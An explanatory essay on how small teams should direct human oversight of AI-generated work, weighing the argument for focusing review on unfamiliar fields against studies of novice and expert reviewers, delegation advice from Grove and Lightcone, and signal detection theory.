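# Where human oversight of AI-assisted work is most needed: reviewing AI output in fields you understand least

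## What the argument says and the rival conclusions drawn from it

People now use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for work in fields they never trained in. A designer might use one to write a privacy notice, or a shop owner to draft a lease. These systems make mistakes, and *oversight* means everything that limits the harm, including reading the output before it goes out, having a qualified person check it, running tests, keeping records of past errors, and ruling out AI for certain jobs. A small team has little time for oversight and has to choose which work to focus on. A common argument is that the time should go to the work the team understands least.

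A software company might have three engineers, a designer, and a founder who does the selling. The engineers use AI to write code, and the founder uses it to write sales emails, a pricing plan, and a contract for a large customer. Nobody at the company is a lawyer. If an AI-written function adds up an invoice wrongly, an engineer will probably notice the same day. But a contract that makes the company liable without limit for the customer's losses reads as smoothly as one that caps its liability, so the founder may not discover the problem until the customer sues.

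For the contract, the founder is the *operator*, the person who asks an AI system for a piece of work and decides whether to use it. An *unfamiliar field* is one in which the operator could neither produce the work unaided nor say what good work looks like. Whether a field is unfamiliar therefore depends on the person. Sales writing is unfamiliar to the engineers but everyday work for the founder, while contract law is unfamiliar to all five.

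### The argument in steps

1. AI output contains errors in every field.
2. A person notices an error by knowing the field.
3. So unnoticed errors gather where the person knows least.
4. So oversight should concentrate there.

The opening premise requires only that the *error rate*, the share of AI outputs of a given kind that contain an error that matters, is above zero everywhere. It doesn't imply that AI is worse at contracts than at code. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) points to fabricated citations, implausible analyses and factual errors in AI-assisted documents, which is roughly enough to support the premise.

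Step 2 is true, with exceptions. Anyone can spot a misspelled customer name, and people who have never written code can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes. For other errors, the argument assumes that reviewers who know less about the field have a lower *detection rate*, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds and fixes. In an experiment that Ma and colleagues ran with 20 professionals, the novices did struggle to evaluate the AI's output.

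An example with invented numbers shows how step 3 follows. Suppose one output in ten contains an error, in both code and contracts. The engineers catch 80% of the errors in code, and the founder catches 20% of those in contracts. Two of every 100 pieces of code then go out with an error, compared with eight of every 100 contracts. The difference comes entirely from the share of errors the reviewers catch.

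That result holds per document. On the same numbers, a company that ships a thousand code changes and signs two contracts a year will let through about twenty bad code changes and most likely no bad contract. "Gather" in step 3 therefore has to mean that unnoticed errors are more frequent per document in unfamiliar work. A team that cares about the total must also consider volume and *loss*, which is what an uncaught error costs in money or its equivalent. One bad liability clause may cost more than twenty bad code changes, but it may not if the code handles payments. The equal error rates are also a simplification. The AI may make fewer errors in a plain confidentiality agreement, which follows a pattern with thousands of published examples, than in unusual code. But an operator who does not know a field also does not know what to tell the AI, such as which country's law should govern the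 contract.

Step 4 is the disputed step, and much of the dispute is about what "oversight" means. People often use the word to mean *review*, in which one person or system examines one piece of AI output before anyone uses it. If oversight means the operator's own review, step 4 is hard to reconcile with step 2. The founder misses errors in the contract for lack of legal knowledge, and rereading it doesn't supply that knowledge. If oversight means any protection, including a lawyer, a standard template or a decision not to use AI for contracts, the conflict disappears. But the argument then needs another premise, which its supporters rarely state, that some available protection works in the unfamiliar field and costs less than the loss it prevents. Whether that premise holds depends on the kind of work, and people who accept steps 1 to 3 have drawn three different conclusions from them.

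### Watch unfamiliar work more closely

Read literally, step 4 implies that the founder should read the contract slowly and the engineers should worry less about their code. The slow reading makes some sense, because the founder knows the deal and can catch mistakes that a lawyer would miss, such as the wrong product name or a promise of weekend support that the company does not offer.

The gain is limited by what the founder knows. A reader can at least puzzle over a harmful clause, but only someone who knows what such contracts contain will notice that a clause that should be there is missing.

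Close reading without knowledge also produces its own errors. The founder may strike out a sentence because it sounds hostile, when it is a standard term that protects the company. An objection to something correct is a *false alarm*. Acting on it is a case of *under-reliance*, which means rejecting or changing AI output that is right. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong. A nervous operator in an unfamiliar field can do both in the same document by deleting a good clause and keeping a bad one. Feeling careful is also weak evidence that the review was good. A team that wants to know how well its reviewers do has to measure it, for instance with *planted errors*, which are mistakes put into a document on purpose to see how many the reviewer finds.

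Review time is also limited. If the engineers spend less time reading code so they can help the founder read the contract, they move from work where they catch most of the errors to work where they catch few.

### Do not delegate what you could not do yourself

Another response to the same premises is to keep AI out of unfamiliar work, or at least to learn the work before handing it over. In *High Output Management*, the Intel executive Andrew Grove (1983) gives managers similar advice about delegating to people. He recommends that managers who have a choice delegate the activities they know best, although many people would delegate unfamiliar ones because they do those badly. He argues that managers remain responsible for the tasks they delegate, and that "delegation without follow-through is abdication". Follow-through means monitoring, which is easier for someone who knows the activity.

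Grove expected readers to dislike this advice. He describes a supervisor who holds out a pencil, tells a subordinate to take it, and does not let go. People cling to work they enjoy, which is often the work they are good at. Under this advice, the software company's engineers would hand routine code to AI freely, because they can judge it, while the founder would write the contract by hand. The weakness is that Grove's advice applies "if you have a choice", and the founder has no choice because they cannot write a contract by hand either.

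Grove's further advice on monitoring applies unevenly to AI. He recommends reviewing rough drafts rather than finished reports, to catch basic problems before anyone polishes the work, and checking details at random rather than checking them all. He also says that how often to check should depend on the subordinate's record with that specific task, not on general ability. This last point suits AI well, since a system's good code is weak evidence that it will write good contracts. But Grove would increase checking when the worker is new to the task, while the step-by-step argument would increase it when the checker is.

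He also describes how managers at Intel approved purchases of capital equipment. They asked the person making the request quite specific questions and approved the purchase if the answers convinced them, which let them judge the thinking without redoing it. This test is probably weaker for a founder with an AI-drafted contract, though it is attractive because asking the system why a clause is there takes almost no effort. An employee who has not thought a purchase through tends to stumble under questioning, but an AI system can fluently defend a bad clause, and the founder would need to know some law to see what is wrong with the defence.

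Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs an online forum and a conference venue, went further than Grove by making this a rule. In an internal memo, since published, it tells staff not to delegate a task they cannot do themselves, unless they have to or the task is highly specialised. The standard is low, since staff may be ten times slower than the person who gets the job, as long as they could do it at all.

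Behind the rule stand three ways in which delegation fails, according to the memo:

- **The delegator has no standard.** Someone who cannot tell good work from bad will probably choose an incompetent worker. A competent one may notice that nobody can judge the result and do less. A delegator who tries to make up for this by demanding the impossible drives the worker to quit, or to lie about how the work is going.
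- **An outsider holds up the project.** The task turns out to be the one everything else waits for. The outsider understands the project less well than the team does, and may find that being indispensable pays.
- **The worker builds something that outlives its purpose.** Asked to do a job, the worker automates it badly or hires others to do it, and in time a small department exists mainly to keep itself going.

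These problems apply to AI to different degrees. The lack of a standard for judging the work applies almost unchanged, apart from the worker's motives, because the founder cannot tell a good contract from a bad one whoever drafted it. Delays from waiting on an outsider are a smaller worry with a system that answers at any hour, but they return when the team hires a human expert. Automation that keeps running after it has served its purpose is a real risk for the founder's sales emails, because an AI-built sequence can go on sending messages for months after everyone has forgotten how it picks the recipients.

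The memo illustrates the rule with a clogged toilet. The staff member should call a plumber, ask what he plans to do, and then make the repair under his supervision. Next time the plumber can work alone, and the staff member will know how long the job takes and whether the plumber is any good. The harder example is a lawsuit from FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The memo does recommend hiring a bankruptcy lawyer, but the staff member should also prepare a defence with language models, take it to the lawyer repeatedly until the main constraints are clear, and then work with the lawyer on the real defence. Writing the first draft is meant to teach the staff member, and the lawyer corrects it. This example is more useful to the company's founder than the rule alone, because it uses AI heavily in an unfamiliar field without depending on the founder's judgment of the law.

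One reader of the published memo objected that specialisation lets people accomplish what they cannot do alone, and that nobody needs to understand fertiliser production before eating breakfast. Another appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least. A staff member who learns plumbing puts off the event invoices, which may be worth more. A third observed that doing a task and evaluating someone else's work on it are related but different skills, which matters here because an operator only needs to evaluate.

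The memo's author replied that people vastly overestimate how deep most expertise goes. He wrote that basic competence at a new task takes a few days, and that learning such things fills about a fifth of his working time. He estimated that a kitchen renovation took around 20 hours of learning, with a contractor showing him how to cut drywall and install cabinets, and said it greatly improved his ability to find good contractors. He answered the point about invoices by saying that a bad plumber who floods the bathroom takes up far more time than the lesson would have. He conceded that the rule might not suit an organisation of hundreds, and said he does not encourage people to run their own electrical lines.

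The reply is persuasive for plumbing, because the learner finds out within the hour whether a repaired toilet leaks. One reader worried about wiring, where an amateur may not discover a mistake until the house burns down. Contracts are closer to wiring. A founder who spends three days studying liability clauses can't tell at the end whether they understood them correctly, and may not find out for years. A few days of study will still help the founder ask a lawyer better questions, but it seems unlikely to make the founder a safe final reader of the contract.

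Programmers have applied the same rule to AI coding agents, systems that carry out a programming task over many steps with little supervision. A blog post, *Only use agents for tasks you already know how to do*, argues that the person who starts the agent still has to check the result, and nobody can check what they do not understand. A passing test is weak evidence if the AI also wrote the test. An author who does not understand the code also leaves all the work of understanding it to the colleague who reviews it. The post allows programmers to use agents on unfamiliar code if they first use AI to research it, write down what they find, and settle the design, because by then they know the task. That is sensible for code, where running the program can expose a false explanation. In a field without such a test, the operator may learn a mistake from the AI and then rely on that mistake to approve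 the AI's work.

### Hand the check to someone who knows the field

The remaining conclusion is that AI should still do the work, but someone with a higher detection rate should review it. For most of the work, that person is already at the company. An engineer can show the founder an AI-written email to a customer, and the founder can show an engineer an AI-written script for the website. Either review takes no more than a few minutes. The pricing plan is harder to review. The founder knows the customers and the engineers know what the product costs to run, but perhaps nobody at the company knows pricing. For the contract, the company needs an *outside expert*, a qualified person not on the team whom the team pays or asks to check the work.

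Bringing in an expert fits the wide meaning of oversight and accepts the argument's premises, because an expert has the knowledge needed to find errors. However, it costs money and takes some days. A lawyer who has never seen the product also will not know that the weekend support does not exist, so the founder still has to check the draft against the facts of the deal.

It also brings back the problem that Lightcone's rule addresses, because a founder who cannot judge a contract may not be able to judge a contract lawyer either. *Favorite quotes from “High Output Management”* reproduces a passage in which Grove interviews a candidate for a job as a cost accountant at Intel. The candidate knew nothing about semiconductors and Grove knew nothing about finance, so Grove took him step by step through how Intel makes a chip and then asked what a finished wafer would cost. The candidate asked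 questions, worked out the accounting principles as he went, and arrived at the correct answer. Grove could follow his reasoning because it concerned a process Grove understood. A founder can try the same with a lawyer by describing how the product might fail a customer and asking what the contract would then require. The founder can also check a lawyer's licence and references, but has no equivalent of either for a single AI-drafted clause.

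### How often people work outside their own field

All this would matter little if the founder's position were rare. Ma and colleagues cite a figure of 16.8% for the share of workplace ChatGPT use in which people take on work outside their own occupation. The figure comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT and has an interest in how widely people use it. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, drew a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users in eight groups of occupations, from engineering to law. An AI model matched each message to an activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. The matches then fell into three groups:

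| What the message concerns | Share of all work messages |
| --- | --- |
| Generic work that many occupations share, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| The user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Another occupation | 16.8% |

Without the generic work, the share for other occupations rises to 43.5%, and among designers it is 75%. For users with a typical volume of messages, 18.9% of all work messages concern another occupation in workspaces of two to five seats, against 16.3% in workspaces of 101 seats or more. Chin and Richmond suggest, as one possible reading, that a worker in a small business may turn to AI to draft marketing copy or review a contract because there is no specialist to ask. The gap is small, however, and among the heaviest users there is no steady pattern by workspace size.

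The 16.8% counts messages, so it does not mean that one worker in six does this. It also measures work outside the user's occupation, which is not the same as work in an unfamiliar field. A founder with the job title "sales" may have a law degree, and an engineer may know nothing about the encryption code that O*NET files under engineering. The data do not show whether anyone used the output, how good it was, or whether a specialist reviewed it. The figure may also be too low. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers, finds that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic categories. If that applies to OpenAI's 61.5%, some of those messages belong to particular occupations, including some other than the user's.

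OpenAI published a second study in September 2026, which the Chinese news agency 财联社 summarised in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). It describes using AI for tasks outside one's own occupation as borrowing expertise. People's prompts for these tasks are about 20 characters shorter than their prompts for their own work and contain more background. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), they also ask for explanations and instructions less often, and ask the AI to check something slightly more often. So most of them are not following Lightcone's advice to learn the task, though some seem to feel the need for a check and ask the AI itself to do it.

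Of the workers who first used AI for customer communication outside their own role, 54.1% did so again the next month, compared with 44.2% for advertising copy and 9.9% for legal research. 财联社 attributes the difference to risk, since a poor marketing email does less damage than a legal mistake. Another possible explanation is that a small company seldom needs legal research two months in a row. Under either explanation, the founder gets regular practice at judging AI-written emails, and customers' replies show which ones worked, but the founder is still nearly a beginner at judging AI-drafted contracts.

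## What people miss when they check AI work in an unfamiliar field

The argument for watching unfamiliar work depends on its second premise, that people catch fewer errors in fields they know less about. They may check less, because they trust the output or see little point in reading something they can't follow. Or they may check as hard as anyone else but find fewer errors. A reminder or a bonus can make someone check more, but it can't teach them a field such as contract law, so a team should care which problem it has.

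The detection rate is roughly the share of the work that a reviewer examines closely, multiplied by the share of errors they recognise in what they examine. The hypothetical 20% for the founder's contracts could mean that they examine half the clauses closely and recognise 40% of the errors there. Examining every clause would then double the detection rate to 40%, and further effort would add nothing. If the founder already examines every clause and recognises one error in five, trying harder won't help at all. Few experiments measure the two shares separately, but their designs often suggest which one was low.

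### Finished-looking work with a hidden error

Ma and colleagues gave 20 people from one large technology company the same data science task and the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five participants were data scientists, and the 15 from outside the field were five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists that normally allows several days and no AI. Participants had 30 minutes and thought aloud while they worked.

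They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and submit it as a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. Such a model has to learn from past examples with known outcomes, in this case a record of who left. This record, called the *label*, was missing from the dataset, which was stated in the written brief. A good answer had to construct a substitute for the label and explain how little a model trained on it can prove.

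An agent given only the brief fills the gap by constructing the label from the same data it then uses to make the prediction, a mistake called *label leakage*. Suppose it counts everyone who sends many late-night emails and attends few meetings as having left. It then uses email and meeting data to train a model to predict who left. The model gets over 90% right because it only has to reproduce the agent's made-up rule, and it has learned nothing about who resigns. A manager who saw the 90% might well decide to build the product.

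Ma and colleagues confirmed in advance that the task produces leakage, so the mistake works much like a planted error. Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of their notebooks contained leakage that their creators didn't notice. Only two participants in the study noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

This supports the premise less than it seems to. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-rated data-science experience. Among the notebooks in which a model was trained, leakage appeared in seven of the nine by novices and four of the six by experts. One more expert notebook with leakage would have given the experts the higher rate. On a wider set of criteria for sound method, the experts averaged 59% and the novices 50%, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. So there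 is good evidence that a serious error can get past almost everyone, but only weak evidence that novices miss such errors more often.

Experts and novices differed more clearly when they had to explain their own work. On five questions, such as what the stand-in label consisted of, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which data their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the AI, and one handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. Knowing the field seems to help only if the person uses that knowledge. Some failures did not involve specialist knowledge, and three experts and five novices could not say whether the dataset contained the label, although the answer was in the brief.

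The novices' notebooks were nonetheless more complete, by 14.6% on average. Half of the novices handed in code that ran from start to finish with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Two designers completed everything the brief asked for but scored zero on understanding. Across both groups, the notebooks of people who understood their work well were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for everyone else. The experts would presumably have finished if they'd had a week instead of 30 minutes, so the trade-off between understanding and completeness may be milder in ordinary work. It is still a problem for the founder, because completeness is the quality that someone outside the field can judge most easily, for example by checking that a contract has a liability clause and a place to sign.

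Novices also overestimated how involved they would be. Before starting, participants predicted their involvement on a five-point scale, from leaving everything to the AI to full human involvement, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. The novices' predictions were 1.08 points too high on average. Seven of the twelve overestimated their involvement and none underestimated it, whereas the experts were about right. One designer who expected to lead the work sent only two prompts. The first pasted in the brief and asked for a plan, and the second asked the AI whether the result met the requirements.

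Some of this gap may come from people honestly describing their usual work. A designer who supervises AI closely on design jobs may stop doing so on a data-science job, which would directly support the claim that people check less outside their field. Only four of the 20 people changed their rating after the session, so a team probably can't find out how well its members reviewed something by asking them.

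Ma and colleagues present all of this as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Their study had 20 participants from a single company, one task and one agent, and it relied on self-reported expertise. Three of the eight experts did not work as data scientists.

### Looking for errors and missing them

A half-hour deadline gives people a reason not to check, but Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, removed most such reasons. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales and business development who used marketing data at least monthly but had never worked in programming or data science. Each participant reviewed an AI's answers to eight business questions about 27 weeks of sales figures from a fictional TV company. Participants read a plain-language account of what the AI had done, which the researchers had corrected wherever it misdescribed the code. A highlighted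 note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8.

They still did badly. No flaw was obvious enough for everyone to catch it, and all ten people missed some of the flaws that could lead to a bad business decision. Several of the misses had little to do with data science:

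- **Price.** The question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten people noticed.
- **Sales peaks.** The AI had to explain sudden peaks in sales and never considered holidays. Most people missed this, although seasons and holidays are basic to marketing.
- **Spending.** The AI looked for the mix of prices and promotion that would sell the most, but only within the ranges the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had before.

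Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they already know when it appears in unfamiliar technical material. The founder's best contribution to reviewing a contract is knowing the deal, but a promise of weekend support may be much harder to spot in the ninth clause of a service schedule than in an email.

Reviewers also noticed wrong statements more often than omissions, even though their instructions covered both. One task required the AI to create new variables to help predict sales, and no reviewer named a variable it should have added. The founder has the same difficulty noticing a clause missing from the contract.

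Ma and colleagues found something similar when they had participants review a flawed notebook without AI. The notebook's text made clear that the analysis excluded everyone who did not use Copilot, and 70% of participants objected. The notebook also contained a correlation of −0.005, practically no relationship, next to text explaining what a negative relationship would mean. Nobody, including the experts, caught this error, which required comparing the text with the number beside it. People tended to judge the text alone.

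Some of the objections Virk and Liu collected were false alarms. A real estate manager, for example, thought the AI should use more of the data for testing a model than for training it, when the usual practice is the reverse. Still, nearly three quarters of the flaws the reviewers found involved technical content, which people with no technical background supposedly cannot judge. But many flaws appeared on only one person's list, so a company that relied on any one reviewer would have missed most of what the others found.

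In a second survey, with 18 new people, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to see. They broke every answer into separate steps, and in half of the answers they added two alternatives to each step. When the answer showed only the steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, but only four of nine did when it also showed alternatives. The steps made a large difference only for this flaw, which was fairly obvious.

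People who read the alternatives found fewer flaws on three tasks, probably because the alternatives were technical and the real flaws were simple. On four other tasks they found clearly more, though the extra flaws were not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that a list of options may prompt people to think harder in general. With nine people per version, this is only weak evidence, but asking an AI system to set out its work in separate steps takes little effort.

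The AI in these surveys was Llama 3.1 70B, an old model that Meta released in 2024. Current systems would surely make fewer of these mistakes, but a marketing manager would be no better at noticing a missing holiday, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to see. A more serious limit is that no data analysts took part, so the surveys show that people who were trying to find mistakes caught few of them, but not that specialists would have caught more.

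### Improving work without knowing what good looks like

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG, a British online trading company, that compared people with different levels of familiarity with a field. The researchers asked 78 employees to outline and then write an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts who regularly write such articles, 26 were marketing specialists who knew roughly what the analysts did but had not written articles themselves, and 40 were software developers and data scientists with no marketing background. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own generative AI tools, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026)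 give the average grades.

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

For outlines, AI removed the differences between the groups. The technology specialists started 0.8 points behind the web analysts and ended 0.07 behind. For full articles, the marketing specialists nearly matched the analysts, but the technology specialists stayed about half a point lower. AI did not improve their articles. Rand gives their average grade as 3.42 with AI and 3.38 without it, while Harvard Business Review gives the reverse.

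AI did save time. Participants needed an average of 22 minutes to write an article with it and 87 without it, according to Rand. A company that wants a passable article from a developer might therefore be happy with the result, but it should not expect the developer to bring the article up to a specialist's standard.

*Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), a magazine article co-written by Bojinov, one of the researchers, reports that the technology specialists often made the AI's text worse. They cut phrases that sounded like marketing, shortened articles below the length that suits search engines, and deleted the lines that invite a reader to act. They were applying the standards of technical documentation, where brevity is a virtue. They saw problems where there were none (false alarms) and then rejected useful text (under-reliance). One data scientist instead added material,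 admitting, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Harvard Business Review reports that many others pasted in the AI's suggestions unchanged, so the same group showed both over-reliance and under-reliance.

This explanation comes from interviews. To prove that the edits made the articles worse, the researchers would have to compare the edited articles with the AI's original drafts. The benchmark group was also small, with twelve web analysts split between those with AI and those without. The grades measure the overall quality of one company's articles, not how many errors a reviewer found. The experiment was designed in 2024 around the AI tools of the time, and Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit they found to move as the tools improve.

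The marketing specialists had no practice at writing these articles, but they knew what good ones looked like, IG's former head of data and AI told Harvard Business Review. Website articles were therefore an unfamiliar field for the developers, whom AI could not help, but not for the marketers. This supports the reader who told Lightcone that doing a task and evaluating it are different skills. It also suggests that Lightcone's rule is stricter than it needs to be, since people who could judge the work did well with AI before they had learned to do it.

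At the small software company, the founder can probably improve an AI-written advertisement without having written one before, because selling is close enough to advertising. The engineers should be more careful about tightening it. Nobody at the company works in a field close to contract law. Developers using AI wrote outlines as good as the analysts' but weaker articles, so an outline that looks sound is little evidence that the same person can judge the finished text.

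### Why people check less of what they know least

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who checked for errors and missed them. Another claim is that people also check less in unfamiliar fields. The novelist Michael Crichton described a popular version of this in a 2002 talk. You read a newspaper article about something you know well and see that the reporter has completely misunderstood it. Then you turn the page and read about a foreign war as if the rest of the paper were reliable. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had once discussed it.

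An engineer could plausibly find a bug in AI-written code and then accept an AI-written contract, but Crichton offered only an anecdote as evidence for this kind of lapse. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern among researchers who work across two fields. Of these researchers, 80% felt highly confident in their main field and 27% in their second, where they found AI most helpful. One participant learned little from it about operations management, her own field, but in labour economics it was "also educating me". This fits Crichton's idea, but a more innocent explanation is that beginners have more to learn from a source that is mostly right.

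People trust AI less after they see it fail, but the drop can be modest. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 American adults each saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids therefore fell by about 6 cents between one error and five, while the tool's value per attempt would fall by about 20 cents if it kept failing at those rates.

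The researchers made sure that everyone saw the errors. An operator in an unfamiliar field usually misses them, and so has no reason to lower their trust. Every program crash corrects the engineers' opinion of AI-written code, while the founder's opinion of AI-written contracts may go uncorrected for years. The experiment does not test Crichton's claim that wariness in one field fails to carry over to another, because people watched and bid on the same sort of diagram.

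For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of what they had used it for. According to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025), people with more confidence in the AI thought less critically about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills did more to verify and refine it. If people are less confident in their skills in unfamiliar fields, they will check AI output less in those fields.

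That is plausible, but the survey cannot establish it because people reported their own critical thinking, and the novices in Ma and colleagues' study show how unreliable such reports can be. Confidence also differs from knowledge, and someone who knows little may be nervous instead of trusting. One designer in that study was the least comfortable of all participants with delegating to AI, but she relied on it anyway. She explained, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She kept reading the agent's output, apparently to check it, while saying that she did not understand it and could not pick out problems. Her notebook scored 38% for sound method.

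Experiments that deliberately give people wrong answers provide firmer evidence. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, and the tempting one is ten. Most participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

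In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with an AI assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles for which it had the right answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

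Across all three experiments, people who consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. Most of the errors therefore came from adopting the AI's answer, and because the puzzles require no special knowledge, the main cause was probably not checking. Consistent with this, the share of wrong AI answers that people rejected rose from 20% to 42% when the researchers paid 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told people immediately whether they were right. Shaw and Nave list low knowledge of the field among the likely causes of surrender, but they did not test it.

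The founder's situation is closer to facing a question that thinking harder can't answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions, and an AI model that was bad at them, so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

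In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of that experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it now does in search engines and word processors.

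Money helped less here than it did with the puzzles. In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Those with AI asked it somewhat less often than those without the incentive, and were right 16% of the time, compared with 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 2% without the incentive, but people with the same incentive and no AI declined 41%. People who can't work out an answer do best to admit it, and they were much less likely to do so when an AI answer was available.

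Before AI, founders who couldn't write a contract knew it because they couldn't produce a draft, so they called a lawyer. Now they can have a fluent draft within a minute. The effect may not be the same size for contracts as for film trivia, since AI-drafted contracts are right far more often than the trivia answers were, and a lawsuit costs far more than the ten cents at stake there. But if a company sends contracts to a lawyer only when the founder feels unsure, a fluent draft may remove the doubt that would have prompted the review.

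## Why more reading may not help, and how experts fail

If a fluent draft can remove the founder's doubts, an obvious remedy is for the founder to read every AI-written contract slowly, even when nothing seems wrong. There are four objections to this remedy or the argument behind it. Careful reading may find few errors if the founder doesn't know the field. Someone who knows less than the AI may make its work worse. Experts, the usual alternative, miss errors too. And the size of the possible loss may be a better guide than familiarity to where review is most needed.

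### Reading harder without knowing more

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong work from right and the reviewer's *threshold*, which is how much evidence of an error they need before they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The distinction matters for the founder because a reviewer who starts catching more errors may have become better at recognising them, or may just be objecting to more things.

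Suppose a company has 100 AI-drafted contracts, and 10 of them contain an error. One reviewer knows no law and objects at random, and another can tell good contracts from bad ones fairly well. Each has a relaxed day and a suspicious day. The numbers are invented:

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesser, relaxed | 2 | 18 |
| Guesser, suspicious | 5 | 45 |
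| Skilled reviewer, relaxed | 8 | 9 |
| Skilled reviewer, suspicious | 9 | 18 |

The guesser catches more than twice as many errors when suspicious as when relaxed, but in both cases only one objection in ten is right, the same rate as picking contracts at random. When the skilled reviewer is relaxed, nearly half of the objections are right.

The standard measure of ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct documents that the reviewer objects to, into positions on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other:

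d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For the skilled reviewer, this is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 on the relaxed day and 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 on the suspicious day. The reviewer's ability stayed the same while the threshold moved. The guesser scores zero on both days.

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula for the best threshold. Without the terms for the value of correct decisions, it is:

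threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

If a false alarm costs $200, because the founder pays a lawyer to look at a sound contract, and a missed error costs $20,000, the threshold is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. This means objecting whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%. A skilled reviewer may be able to identify some contracts with a lower chance than that. For the guesser, every contract has a 10% chance of containing an error both before and after reading, so reading has no effect on the decision. The guesser's best policy is to send every contract to the lawyer, or to send none if a false alarm costs $5,000.

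Measures meant to make people more careful with AI advice often make them accept less of it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw AI advice that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a notice urging them to verify the advice, some saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and some received hints instead of a direct answer. These measures reduced over-reliance, but people generally also rejected more of the advice that would have helped them.

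The exception was the notice, which improved people's decisions on the logic questions. Those questions need no special knowledge, so someone who slows down has a fair chance of working out the answer. A founder who slows down over a liability clause usually doesn't have that chance, because judging the clause takes legal knowledge.

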